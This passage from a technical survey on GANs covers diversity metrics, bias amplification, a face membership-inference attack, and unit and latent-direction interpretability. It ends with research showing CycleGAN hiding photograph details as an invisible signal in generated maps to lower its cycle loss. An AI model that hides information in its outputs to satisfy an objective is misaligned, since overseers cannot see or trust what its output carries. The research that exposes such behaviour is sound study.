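| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 0.59 | 0.48 (BigGAN-deep) | about 0.63 |

On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has the better FID, 1.85 against 1.96, but clearly lower recall, so ranking the two models by FID alone would favour the less varied one. The ImageNet rows suggest that a modern GAN can come close to diffusion models in variety, at least for small pictures. Recall depends on the features, the number of samples and the size of the spheres, and even a second set of real photographs would probably score below 1, because some pictures have no close neighbours. A recall of 0.59 therefore does not mean that the generator cannot make 41% of the photographs.

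Recall also depends almost entirely on whether the generator makes something near a real image, and hardly at all on how often. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) tested this with 10,000 generated digits, 1,000 of each kind, by replacing each digit from 1 to 9 with a zero at a given probability. At a probability of 0.9, about 9,100 of the 10,000 images would be zeros. Standard precision and recall did not change until the probability reached 1 and the other digits were gone, while FID rose as the probability increased.

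When the kinds of image in the training data are known, as with StackedMNIST, a developer can count how many the generator produces. Out of 1,000 kinds, Huang and colleagues list 99 for DCGAN, 940 for StyleGAN2 and all 1,000 for the finished R3GAN. A model that produces every kind can still have worse proportions than one that misses 60. Adversarial score matching also produced all 1,000, but its divergence from an even mix was 1.49, compared with 0.42 for StyleGAN2 and 0.029 for R3GAN.

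### The birthday-paradox test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, wanted to estimate, without comparing a generator to the data, how many different images it can make. Their test relies on the fact that in a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because the group contains 253 pairs.

Suppose a generator produces N different images, all equally often. Any two samples match with probability 1/N, and s samples form s(s − 1)/2 pairs. The chance of at least one duplicate is then approximately

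1 − e^(−s²/2N)

and it reaches one half when s is about 1.18√N. For N = 250,000, the square root is 500 and s is about 589. As a check, 589 samples form 173,166 pairs, so the expected number of matches is 0.69, and e^(−0.69) is one half. A developer can therefore learn something about a quarter of a million images by examining fewer than 600.

Generators practically never repeat an image exactly, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates:

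1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to find the 20 closest pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any would count as the same image.
4. Repeat with new batches, and vary s until about half of the batches contain a duplicate.

They then estimated the number of images as roughly s². (Inverting the formula above gives a somewhat lower figure, s²/1.39.)

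Their results come from 2017 and concern the GANs of that time. They trained several on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, a batch of about 400 faces had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate, which suggests fewer than 160,000 different faces, less than the size of the training set. A GAN called ALI, which also trains an encoder from images back to latent vectors, needed about 1,000 faces, which suggests up to a million different ones. For a Stacked GAN trained on CIFAR-10, they tested each class separately. Aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed batches of 500, but cars and frogs needed only 50. By the same rule, this generator made about 2,500 different cars, while CIFAR-10 contains 6,000 photographs of cars.

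The duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so these generators lacked variety even though they had not memorised their data. When Arora and Zhang enlarged DCGAN's discriminator, the estimated number of distinct images grew roughly in proportion and then levelled off. They called this experiment crude, but the growth fits the theorem linking a generator's variety to the size of its discriminator.

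A duplicate is evidence that a fairly small set of images accounts for much of the output, but it does not limit the total number of distinct images. If a generator produced one particular face 10% of the time and billions of others equally often, a batch of 20 would have a 61% chance of containing that face at least twice, and the rule would then give an estimate of 400 images. Arora and Zhang acknowledge this and reply that such lopsided output would itself be a failure. A batch without duplicates is also informative, because 640 samples from a generator with only 10,000 equally likely images would almost certainly include a match.

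The test also depends on what counts as the same picture. CelebA has about 11,000 people, so 400 real photographs would contain around seven pairs showing the same person, usually in different poses. The automatic search can miss duplicates, which makes the estimated number of images too high. The test hardly works for blurry pictures. The closest pairs that Arora and Zhang found among generated bedrooms were corrupted images with the same noise pattern. These corrupted images made up about 5% of the output. Even where the test works, it does not identify the missing images.

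### Objects that disappear

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, found a way to name them. They took 10,000 real and 10,000 generated scenes and ran a segmentation network on all of them, which labels every pixel with one of 336 classes, such as bed, curtain or person. They then compared how much area each class occupied in the two sets. Putting these areas into the FID formula in place of the Inception features gives a distance that a developer can trace back to particular objects. The results for bedrooms were:

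| Compared with real bedrooms | Distance |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of real bedrooms | 5.6 |

The last row measures the noise from using finite samples, and StyleGAN was still well above it. It produced the right amount of bed, curtain and cushion but too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN left out much more, including cushions, carpets and lamps. A version trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on kitchens produced too few chairs. Rarity does not explain all of these shortfalls, because the church generator was more likely to drop people than fountains, even though people are more common in the church photographs.

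A shortfall could mean that the generator doesn't draw people, or that it draws them too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. To find out, Bau and colleagues took photographs containing an object missing from the generated images and searched for the closest image the generator could produce. Searching over latent vectors failed for a network of 15 layers, even when the target was one of the generator's own images, so they removed the early layers and searched over the inputs to the later ones. The later layers can make every image that the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they cannot reproduce a photograph, the whole generator cannot either.

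This search reconstructed the generator's own images almost perfectly. For photographs of churches, it reproduced the buildings but omitted large human figures and fence bars, and the pictures looked as if these had never been there. When the bedroom generator was used to reconstruct a photograph of a dining room, a table with a white cloth looked like a bed with a white sheet in the result.

The clean omissions help explain how a generator can drop objects and still produce convincing images, since a church with nobody in front of it is a plausible picture. The evidence that the generator cannot produce these objects is a little weaker than it looks. The search was accurate on images that the generator had made, but it may not find the best match for a photograph unlike those images. The area statistics don't depend on the search, but they cover only objects that the segmentation network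 can label.

### Groups that shrink

An imbalance in the data can also grow during training. For *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) collected 17,245 portraits of engineering professors from American universities, most of them white men. They trained DCGAN and Progressive GAN on these portraits three times each, with different random seeds, and took 50 images from every run. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether each face had mostly masculine or feminine features and whether the skin was white or non-white. Each worker saw only real or only generated faces, and a majority vote determined how each face was classified.

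| | Mostly feminine features | Non-white skin |
|---|---|---|
| Real portraits | 20% | 24% |
| DCGAN | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Progressive GAN | no clear collapse | 11.3% |

The samples are small. The percentages match 50 real portraits and 150 generated ones for each model, so DCGAN's 1.3% is two faces. DCGAN's declines are still too large to attribute to chance, with p-values of 0.003 for gender and less than one in ten million for skin colour. The evidence against Progressive GAN is weaker. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for skin colour, but the same test on 12 of 50 real portraits and 17 of 150 generated ones gives about 0.014.

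Some of DCGAN's decline may also reflect poor image quality. The portraits were only 64 by 64 pixels, and the workers could answer that a face was neither masculine nor feminine or that they couldn't tell its skin colour. Workers agreed less about DCGAN's feminine and non-white faces, which Jain and colleagues took as a sign of lower quality. A developer who added such images to another system's training set would reduce the minority's share of the set and make its faces harder to recognise.

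In a further experiment they trained CycleGAN, which converts one kind of picture into another, to make celebrities look like engineering professors. It added glasses, but also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and gave women more masculine features. They show examples but do not report how often these changes occurred. Here the generator moved the result towards the majority even though its input was a picture of the person.

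### Copied people

A generator can also memorize too much of its training data. Searching for the training photograph closest to each generated image can rule out an exact copy, but it might miss a real person from the training data shown with a new expression in new lighting, because no single photograph would be a close match.

Webster and colleagues tested for this kind of copying. They trained StyleGAN on photographs of a limited number of people from VGGFace2, a collection made for face recognition, with about 350 photographs of each. Separately, they trained a classifier to recognise all 8,631 people in their version of the collection, using none of the photographs that had gone into the GAN. They then generated 17,262 faces, two for every person the classifier knew, and let it assign each face to the person it most resembled. If the classifier chose someone more than 20 times, they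 flagged that person as probably part of the GAN's training data. The counts below follow from the percentages they report:

| People in the GAN's training set | People flagged | Correctly flagged | Share correct | Share correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69 | 17 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 111 | 59 | 41 | 69% | 1.3% |
| 220 | 49 | 37 | 76% | 2.5% |
| 440 | 28 | 12 | 43% | 5.1% |
| 880 | 21 | 3 | 14% | 10.2% |

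When the training set contained 220 people, three out of four people the attack flagged as being in it actually were. The attacker needed only the generator's output and other photographs of the people being tested. With 880 people in the training set, the attack was barely better than guessing. The strict threshold is partly responsible, because 17,262 faces divided among 880 people come to fewer than 20 each. But a threshold of two did little better, with 12.5% of its flags correct.

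A large and varied training set did not protect people who appeared in it unusually often. In another test, the set had 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each. The attack found 22.5% of those 80 people. Of all the people it flagged, 56% were in that group, compared with 0.9% by guessing.

Longer training made the leak worse. After about 17,000 iterations, StyleGAN's FID stopped improving, but the attack's precision kept rising. A developer who watched only FID would have seen no reason to stop. Webster and colleagues suggest ending training when FID levels off and using a dataset with more people and a more even number of photographs of each.

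*This Person (Probably) Exists* shows that some GANs generate faces of real people, contrary to the belief made popular by the website This Person Does Not Exist. Its experiments did not attack the model behind the site. The low success rate with 880 people does not prove privacy, because it depends on how good the classifier is. The paper also notes that ruling out overfitting is much harder than detecting it.

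Other kinds of generative model also copy training images. Stein and colleagues tested many kinds and found memorised images in those trained on small, simple datasets such as CIFAR-10, but not necessarily in those trained on ImageNet. In both studies, the size and make-up of the training set strongly influenced how much a generator revealed about its training data.

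## Tracing how the generator builds an image

Measuring a generator's pictures can show that its pictures of churches lack people, but not how it draws a church. To learn how, researchers read and change the numbers inside the network while it runs. Some look for units that correspond to objects, and others look for directions in the latent space along which one property of the picture changes, such as the age of a face.

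### Matching units to objects

A layer of a convolutional generator outputs a stack of small grids, called units. Each cell in a grid holds a number for one area of the picture. In a Progressive GAN that makes living rooms, the fourth layer has 512 units. If one of them has high numbers wherever the finished picture shows a sofa, it may be related to sofas.

Bau and colleagues gave a procedure for finding such units in *GAN Dissection*:

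1. Generate a sample of images, such as 1,000, and record every unit's grid.
2. Enlarge each grid to the size of the picture and mark the pixels where its value exceeds a threshold.
3. Run a segmentation network on the picture to mark the pixels that belong to each class of object.
4. Measure how far the unit's area and the object's area overlap.
5. Label the unit with the class that it matches best.

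The overlap measure in step 4 is called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(u, c) = (average over z of |A ∩ S|) / (average over z of |A ∪ S|)

For the image made from latent vector z, A is the set of pixels where unit u exceeds its threshold, and S is the set that the segmentation network labels as class c. The formula divides the number of pixels in both A and S by the number in at least one of them. If a unit marks 300 pixels, trees cover 400, and 200 pixels are in both, the IoU is 200/500, or 0.4. The program uses a separate set of images to pick, for each unit and class, the threshold that makes the unit's area most informative about the object's position.

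Generators trained without object labels still had units that matched particular kinds of object. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. The same layer had 31 units that matched tables or parts of them, and the living-room generator had 65 for sofas. A generator of conference rooms had separate units for people's heads and bodies.

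However, the standard for a match was low. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a match if its IoU was above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy was above 75%. If a unit and an object each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of only 10 pixels meets the IoU threshold.

What the units matched varied by layer. In the living-room generator, which has 14 convolutional layers, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, apart from two that responded to the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. The number of units that matched objects also grew during training.

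The discriminator can affect what researchers find in the generator. When Progressive GAN's discriminator received a measure of how much the images in a batch differ, the generator's units matched over 40% more types of object, part and material. Adding a normalisation step at each layer then increased the number of matching units by 19%.

### Switching units off and on

A unit that matches trees may not cause them. To test for a causal effect, Bau and colleagues changed some units at one layer and let the rest of the network finish the picture. To switch a unit off, they set it to zero. To switch it on, they set it to its average value at places where the object normally appears. The average causal effect (ACE) of a set of units U on a class c is

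ACE(U → c) = (average over z and P of s_c(x_on)) − (average over z and P of s_c(x_off))

P is the grid location where they intervened. x_on is the image with the units forced on at P, and x_off is the image with them forced off there. The function s_c is 1 where the segmentation network detects class c and 0 elsewhere. If the network detects a tree at 60% of the tested places with the units on and at 5% with them off, the ACE is 0.55. To compare rare objects with common ones, Bau and colleagues divided the ACE by how often the class normally appears.

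Most objects depend on several units, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to test one by one. The program instead gives each unit a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the intervention affects it. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that keeps the chosen set small. The 20 units with the highest numbers form the set for that object, and the same set applies to every image.

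Switching off 20 units in the conference-room generator removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. In some scenes, a similar object such as a painting replaced the window.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned to include it in nearly every scene of a given type. Conference rooms nearly always have chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. But the result could also come from removing only 20 units for every class. If chairs depend on 60 units, the remaining 40 may be enough to draw them. Removing larger sets of units would help distinguish these explanations.

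Switching units on had more varied effects. Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at a single position in pictures of churches. On a building, this produced a door whose size, material and orientation suited the surrounding wall. It worked particularly well where there was already a window. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, traced the inserted door signal through the later layers. They measured how much each channel changed relative to its usual size, then averaged these changes within each layer. The average change was small at layer 4 and peaked at layer 12. By the last convolutional layer, the effect was larger near buildings than near trees or sky, so the later layers respond to the same signal differently depending on what surrounds it. Bau and colleagues call this a veto and list how the network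 carries it out as an unanswered question.

### Units that cause faults

The same procedure can locate the source of visible defects. For each unit, a person looks at the ten images that activate it most and notes whether they share a fault. Bau and colleagues needed about ten minutes to find 20 such "artifact" units among the 512 in one layer. They then switched these off and compared the results with the original images:

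| Version | FID | Share of comparisons in which people found it more realistic than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random units are an important control because they show that switching off 20 arbitrary units would not have helped. However, these FIDs come from 10,000 images chosen because they strongly activated the artifact units, so they measure how much the repair improves the generator's faulty images. The FID of its ordinary output would improve by less. *On the Units of GANs* reports different scores for this comparison, 52.87 before and 32.11 after, without explaining the change, but the proportional improvement is almost the same.

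Bau and colleagues also automated the search. They generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, computed the FID of the 10,000 images that activated it most. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also on the list made by hand. Chance would give an overlap of about one.

### What the labels leave out

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label the 512 units in the fourth layer of the living-room generator. The workers saw the areas that most activated a unit and described them in one or two words. Five to nine workers labelled each unit. For 201 units, or 39%, at least half of the labels were the same word.

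The automatic procedure gave confident labels to 154 of these 201 units. It used the same word as the people for 104, and most of the other labels were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". One disagreement shows that a label can depend on the number of images examined. People who saw a unit's top 20 images called it a sofa unit, but across 1,000 images it responded mostly to ceilings. Another unit responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, and the segmentation network has no class for these.

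The remaining 311 units may respond to things that have no common name, or they may be meaningful only in combination. Either way, describing this layer in terms of sofas and fireplaces leaves out most of its units.

Even a unit with a clear label may not keep that label. In *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained generators on Places365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of place. One generator received the correct kind of place along with the latent vector. For the other, which was self-conditioned, the training program sorted the photographs into 100 clusters and gave the generator a cluster number instead.

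Liu and colleagues applied GAN Dissection to a layer of 1,024 units under 20 different conditions. From one condition to another, 663 units changed meaning in the self-conditioned generator and 562 in the generator with correct labels. Some units that drew people in one cluster drew trees in another, while units for water and sky tended to keep their roles. They counted any match with an IoU above 0.04, so some of the changes could be between two weak matches. But the units that switched between people and trees suggest that a developer who labels a unit under one condition should check it again under others.

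### Directions that change one property

Instead of looking at individual units, researchers can also look at the latent vector. If adding a certain list of numbers to any latent vector makes the resulting face look older, that list is a latent direction for age. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, found such directions with the help of a classifier:

1. Generate 500,000 faces and keep their latent vectors.
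2. Use a classifier to score every face for an attribute, such as smiling.
3. Take the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Use 70% of these to fit a flat boundary that separates the latent vectors of the two groups.
5. Take the direction n at right angles to the boundary, and edit a face by replacing z with z + αn.

A positive α adds more of the attribute and a negative one removes it. The boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat sheet in 512 dimensions, and n has length 1. A random latent vector's distance from the boundary follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so fewer than one in a million vectors lie more than 5 away. The whole vector is typically about 22.6 long. A move of 3 can therefore take a face well across the boundary while changing its latent vector only slightly.

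Shen and colleagues tested five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For Progressive GAN, each boundary put over 95% of the held-out faces on the correct side, and over 75% of the 480,000 faces that were not among the extremes. Many of those 480,000 faces are ambiguous, and the classifier may have scored them wrongly. But 75% would be a weak result for a rare attribute like eyeglasses, since always answering "no glasses" could do better.

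Changing one attribute can also change others. In Progressive GAN's faces, age, gender and eyeglasses were correlated, and the same correlations existed in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues reduced this effect by removing from one direction the part that it shares with another:

new direction = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

Here n₁ · n₂ measures how much the two directions have in common. If it is 0.4 for age and gender, each step of 1 towards greater age also moves the face 0.4 towards male. Subtracting 0.4 times the gender direction cancels the movement towards male. In the paper's examples, the edited faces then aged without becoming more masculine.

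They also labelled 4,000 faulty images by hand and found a direction for image quality. Moving along it corrected some of the faults. Moving too far in any direction produced a different person.

### Why StyleGAN's intermediate space is easier to read

StyleGAN first passes its latent vector z through an eight-layer mapping network, which turns it into another list of 512 numbers, w. The network that produces the image receives w, rather than z, at every layer. Researchers call the space of original vectors Z and the intermediate space W.

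The values in Z have to follow a bell curve, which makes it hard for each number to control one property. Suppose half the people in a training set are men with short hair, a quarter are women with short hair and a quarter are women with long hair. If Z had only two numbers, and the generator used the sign of the first for gender and the sign of the second for hair length, each of the four combinations would come up a quarter of the time. A quarter of the pictures would then show men with long hair. The training set has none, so the discriminator would learn to reject them.

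The generator has to use those latent vectors for something else, such as more men with short hair. The second number then affects hair length for women but not for men. Moving the first number from female to male while the second stays on the long-haired side changes both sex and hair length.

The mapping network can avoid this problem because W does not have to follow any fixed distribution. It can send the unwanted quarter of latent vectors to the region for men with short hair and leave the region for men with long hair empty. One number in W can then represent gender and the other hair length. The loss does not require this arrangement, but Karras and colleagues argue that training favours it because realistic images should be easier to generate from it.

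Measurements support their argument. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, compared Z and W in StyleGAN2 with a third space, S. For each channel in the network, S has a separate number, the style parameter, which sets how strongly the channel acts. The network calculates all of these from w. Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and used classifiers to score them for 31 attributes, such as grey hair and lipstick. They then rated each space from 0 to 1:

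| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Disentanglement is high when each number captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high when each attribute depends on at most one number. Informativeness is how accurately a simple model can predict the attributes from the numbers. These ratings cover only attributes that have a classifier, so they do not show whether S separates everything else in a face equally well.

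Shen and colleagues also found that flat boundaries separate attributes better in W than in Z. The directions for different attributes in W were almost at right angles, but their effects could still overlap. For example, making a person look older could also add eyeglasses.

Karras and colleagues introduced W without changing the discriminator or the loss, so this part of StyleGAN's readability comes from the design of the generator.

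The design also makes it possible to see what each stage of drawing contributes. Karras and colleagues took two faces, A and B, and gave some layers the w of B and the rest the w of A. The result depended on which layers received B:

| Layers that received B | What the picture took from B |
|---|---|
| 4×4 to 8×8 cells | Pose, face shape, general hairstyle, eyeglasses |
| 16×16 to 32×32 cells | Smaller facial features, whether the eyes are open |
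| 64×64 to 1,024×1,024 cells | Mainly colours and fine texture |

The separation works because each layer normalises its channels, which erases their previous scale, before it applies the new style. Training also encouraged the separation by using two latent vectors for 90% of the images generated during training and switching between them at a random layer. When Karras and colleagues mixed two vectors in finished generators, the FID was 5.11 with this training and 8.22 without it.

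StyleGAN also adds fresh random noise at each layer. Changing only the noise moves individual hairs and alters small background details, but leaves the person and pose the same. Without such noise, a generator has to produce this irregular detail from the latent vector alone, which can lead to visibly repeating patterns.

### Finding directions without labels

InterFaceGAN can find directions only for attributes that a developer has thought of. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used principal component analysis (PCA) to find directions without choosing attributes first. PCA finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which the points vary most, and so on. For StyleGAN, *GANSpace* draws many random latent vectors, converts each to w and applies PCA to the w vectors. To edit a picture, the user adds a multiple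 of one of these directions to its w.

BigGAN has no W, so Härkönen and colleagues applied PCA to the output of its first layer. They then used linear regression to find the directions in the latent space that best correspond to the resulting components.

In every model examined, large changes in layout and viewpoint came only from the first 20 components. In StyleGAN2, the first 100 of the 512 components were enough to describe a picture's overall appearance, and the rest controlled subtler details. In a generator of cat images, fixing the first eight components and randomising the rest kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat and background changed. Fixing eight random directions did not have this effect.

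The directions PCA finds have no labels, so a person has to try each one and see what changes in the image. Many directions also change several properties at once. In faces, the second component changed both head rotation and gender, but applying it only to the first three layers changed mostly rotation. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. They got cleaner edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of each other.

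Some of the combined effects seem to come from the training photographs. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, turning a dog's head often opened its mouth, and making a face more masculine could add a microphone. Other edits had little or no effect on some faces. A direction that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on children, and a lipstick direction had little or no effect on men, which testing it only on women would not have revealed.

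In BigGAN, the meaning of a direction could also depend on the class of image. One direction zoomed in or out for every class that Härkönen and colleagues tested, but a direction that made the picture bluer might mean winter for one class and night for another.

### Single channels

Wu and colleagues looked for individual numbers in S that control one visible attribute. For StyleGAN2 at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, S contains 9,088 numbers. Of these, 3,040 belong to layers that convert the network's features into colours, and none of them had a localised effect. The other 6,048 act on the features.

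To find where each of these channels acts, the program calculates how the picture would change if the channel's value changed slightly. It does this for 1,000 images and compares the affected area with regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. Wu and colleagues called a channel locally active if it mainly affected the same region in most images and the next most common region at most half as often.

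| Generator | Locally active channels | Share of feature channels |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,871 of 6,048 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 913 of 5,952 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 421 of 5,376 | 7.8% |

Most of these channels were in the middle layers, as were the object units in GAN Dissection. In the face generator, more than half acted on clothes or hair. Some were so specific that separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it had and whether it had an earring.

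A channel that acts on one region does not always have a clear meaning. For each region of the face, Wu and colleagues inspected the ten most localised channels and judged between four and ten of them to be meaningful. They acknowledge that this judgement was subjective.

They also searched for channels that control a chosen attribute, such as grey hair. The method needs only a few example images:

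1. For each example, measure how far every channel is from its average over all generated images, in standard deviations.
2. For each channel, calculate the mean and the spread of these differences over the examples.
3. Divide the size of the mean by the spread, and rank the channels by the result.

Suppose one channel averages 3 standard deviations above normal in pictures of people with grey hair, with a spread of 0.5. Its score is 3 / 0.5 = 6. A channel that averages 1 standard deviation above normal, with a spread of 1, scores 1. The first channel is unusual in nearly all the examples, so it is the better candidate.

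Using 1,000 examples for each of 26 attributes, Wu and colleagues found at least one controlling channel for 16 attributes. For 14 of those, the top-scoring channel was a controlling one. When they searched only channels that act on the relevant part of the face, 20 examples were enough to put a controlling channel in the top five over 92% of the time, whereas InterFaceGAN used 20,000 examples.

The other ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had no single channel. These words may each describe several visible changes at once. For example, a generator could represent a face's age through skin, hair and proportions without using a single number for age.

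### Newer tools, and the discriminator

Since 2023, many researchers have moved from studying individual units to using sparse autoencoders, mainly on language models. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the problem these address, which is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The suspected reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across many units.

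For example, two units could represent three features. A sofa might add (1, 0) to their values, a tree (−0.5, 0.87) and a door (−0.5, −0.87). Trees and doors lower the first unit's value by the same amount, so that value alone cannot distinguish them. The two values together identify the object if only one is present.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It converts a layer's values, x, into a much longer list, f, and then rebuilds x from f. Its loss is

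loss = average of (‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ · sum of |f|)

The second term pushes most entries of f to zero, so each layer's state becomes a combination of a few features. Researchers then look at what activates each feature, much as Bau and colleagues did with units.

Very little research on sparse autoencoders concerns GANs. A brief search for work since mid-2024 found no study that applied one to a GAN's generator or discriminator. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) covers image encoders, models that combine images with text, and diffusion models, and shows that the autoencoders' features can steer the diffusion models' output. *SALVE* (2025) cites a related study of text-to-image diffusion models, *One-step is enough*. Sparse autoencoders could probably help with one-step models that developers have distilled with a discriminator. It is unknown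 whether they would help explain the 311 unlabelled units in the living-room generator.

Researchers have studied discriminators much less than generators. Bau and colleagues chose to study the generator because it has to represent everything needed to make an image, whereas the discriminator learns only the differences between real and generated images. But those differences guide the generator's training.

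Liu and colleagues' experiments give some indirect evidence of what a discriminator learns. Their self-conditioned GAN clusters photographs by the values in the discriminator's last hidden layer. On ImageNet, the clusters partly agreed with the true classes, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, while random clusters scored 0.007. Many clusters grouped people or animals together and did not match the dataset's classes.

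They also trained a linear classifier to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a discriminator's last layer of features. It was right 59.8% of the time for a discriminator trained without the R1 gradient penalty, but only 30.7% for one trained with it. Both discriminators had received the true classes during training, so one trained without labels might do worse. The comparison suggests that the penalty can make a discriminator's features less informative about what is in the picture. It does not show which differences the discriminator used to tell real images from generated ones.

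*The Deepfake Detective* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a network that separates real pictures from deepfakes. In each layer, far fewer of the autoencoder's features were active than were available. A discriminator has a similar task, but its features might be quite different because it trains against a generator that keeps changing, while a detector normally learns from a fixed set of fakes.

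### From controlling trees to understanding the generator

Bau and colleagues could remove trees from pictures of churches by switching off a fixed set of units, and the buildings remained. This result alone may not mean that they understood how the generator draws a church. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers a useful standard for claims of understanding. An explanation should make sense to people, be testable in controlled experiments and allow precise changes to the model's behaviour.

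The tree units do well by this standard. Their label is easy to understand, and switching them off is a controlled experiment that produces the predicted change in images that weren't used to choose the units. That may be enough for a developer who wants to generate images of churches without trees.

However, knowing that a unit controls trees does not reveal how the network combines it with other units. Suppose a generator draws a tree only when units A and B are both active. Switching off either one removes the tree. If instead either unit were enough on its own, switching off just one would do nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Searching for sets of units makes this mistake less likely, but a researcher who finds a set of 20 units still does not know how they combine.

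The average causal effect also doesn't show how the result varies. An ACE of 0.5 could mean that the units work half the time everywhere, or always on grass and never in the sky. The door experiment is closer to the second case. A developer can learn from it where doors will appear, but would need to understand the later layers to predict the result in an untested scene.

Most of the network also remains unexplained, even where the evidence is best. People agreed on a word for 39% of the units in one layer of the living-room generator, and 31% of StyleGAN2's feature channels for faces were locally active. Some of the rest may be unimportant. When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 random units as a control, the FID was almost unchanged. But the FID might not change noticeably if a rare object disappeared, so this doesn't show that those units do nothing.

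A similar generator trained without a discriminator would have the same gaps. But adversarial training makes it harder to explain why the generator developed tree units, because the discriminator kept changing.

It is also hard to explain why a particular church has a tree on its left. Researchers can identify the units that were active there, but the first three layers compute those units' values from the latent vector and so determine whether a tree appears. GAN Dissection finds the least in these early layers. In the living-room generator, almost none of the first layer's units matched an object.

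## Finding what the generator does that nobody asked for

GAN Dissection can find the units that produce trees because researchers already know to look for trees. They have no such starting point for a behavior that nobody has noticed. Even the search for artifact units relied on faults that a person or FID could detect.

Generators develop such behaviors because training corrects only what changes a loss. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the discriminator's score rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in the first and does not depend on the second. The gradient then adjusts the generator's weights to brighten the first pixel but does not constrain the second, which can take any value. In an image with about three million values, the score rises fastest in one direction, and tiny changes at right angles to it have practically no effect. That direction differs between images and shifts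 as the discriminator trains, so training eventually covers many directions, though not necessarily all of them. The co-adaptation that Li and colleagues suspected in ROAD would leave further gaps. The generator's behavior in these gaps depends on its other losses, its layers and its starting weights.

### A photograph stored in a map

CycleGAN, the image converter that lightened some celebrities' skin, has an additional loss of this kind. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One generator, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators train them to produce convincing maps and photographs, but neither checks that a map shows the same place as the photograph it came from. A further term, the cycle-consistency loss, is there to ensure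 this:

cycle loss = average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + average of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. The first part is small when a photograph changes little after being converted to a map and back. This loss was meant to make F draw each street and building in the right place, since G would need them to rebuild the photograph.

G's reconstructions included details that were not visible in F's maps. One photograph, which was not in the training set, showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. F's map showed that area as solid grey, yet G reproduced every dot. Chu and colleagues saw the same thing with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with CycleGANs trained on other kinds of image.

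They suspected that the map contained more than they could see, and tested this in several ways:

- They amplified the local contrast of a generated map. Areas that had looked blank turned out to contain a fine pattern, which a real map treated the same way did not show.
- They added random noise to the map. A standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little to see, was enough to disrupt the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction.
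- They added noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel. This had little effect, so most of the information about the photograph was in fine, faint detail and not in the visible streets and blocks.
- They edited a tree into a grass field at two different places, recorded how each edit changed the map, and added both changes to the original map. G then produced a photograph with both trees.

The cycle loss rewarded this signal. A map leaves out roof colours and the positions of trees, so many photographs fit the same map, and no network could recover the right one from the visible map alone. The loss still penalises every wrong roof colour. F and G can lower it by storing the missing details in the map, as long as the discriminator for maps does not penalise the result. A map of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values, so a faint signal that either leaves each value alone or raises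 it by one level could store 24 kilobytes, enough for a small compressed photograph.

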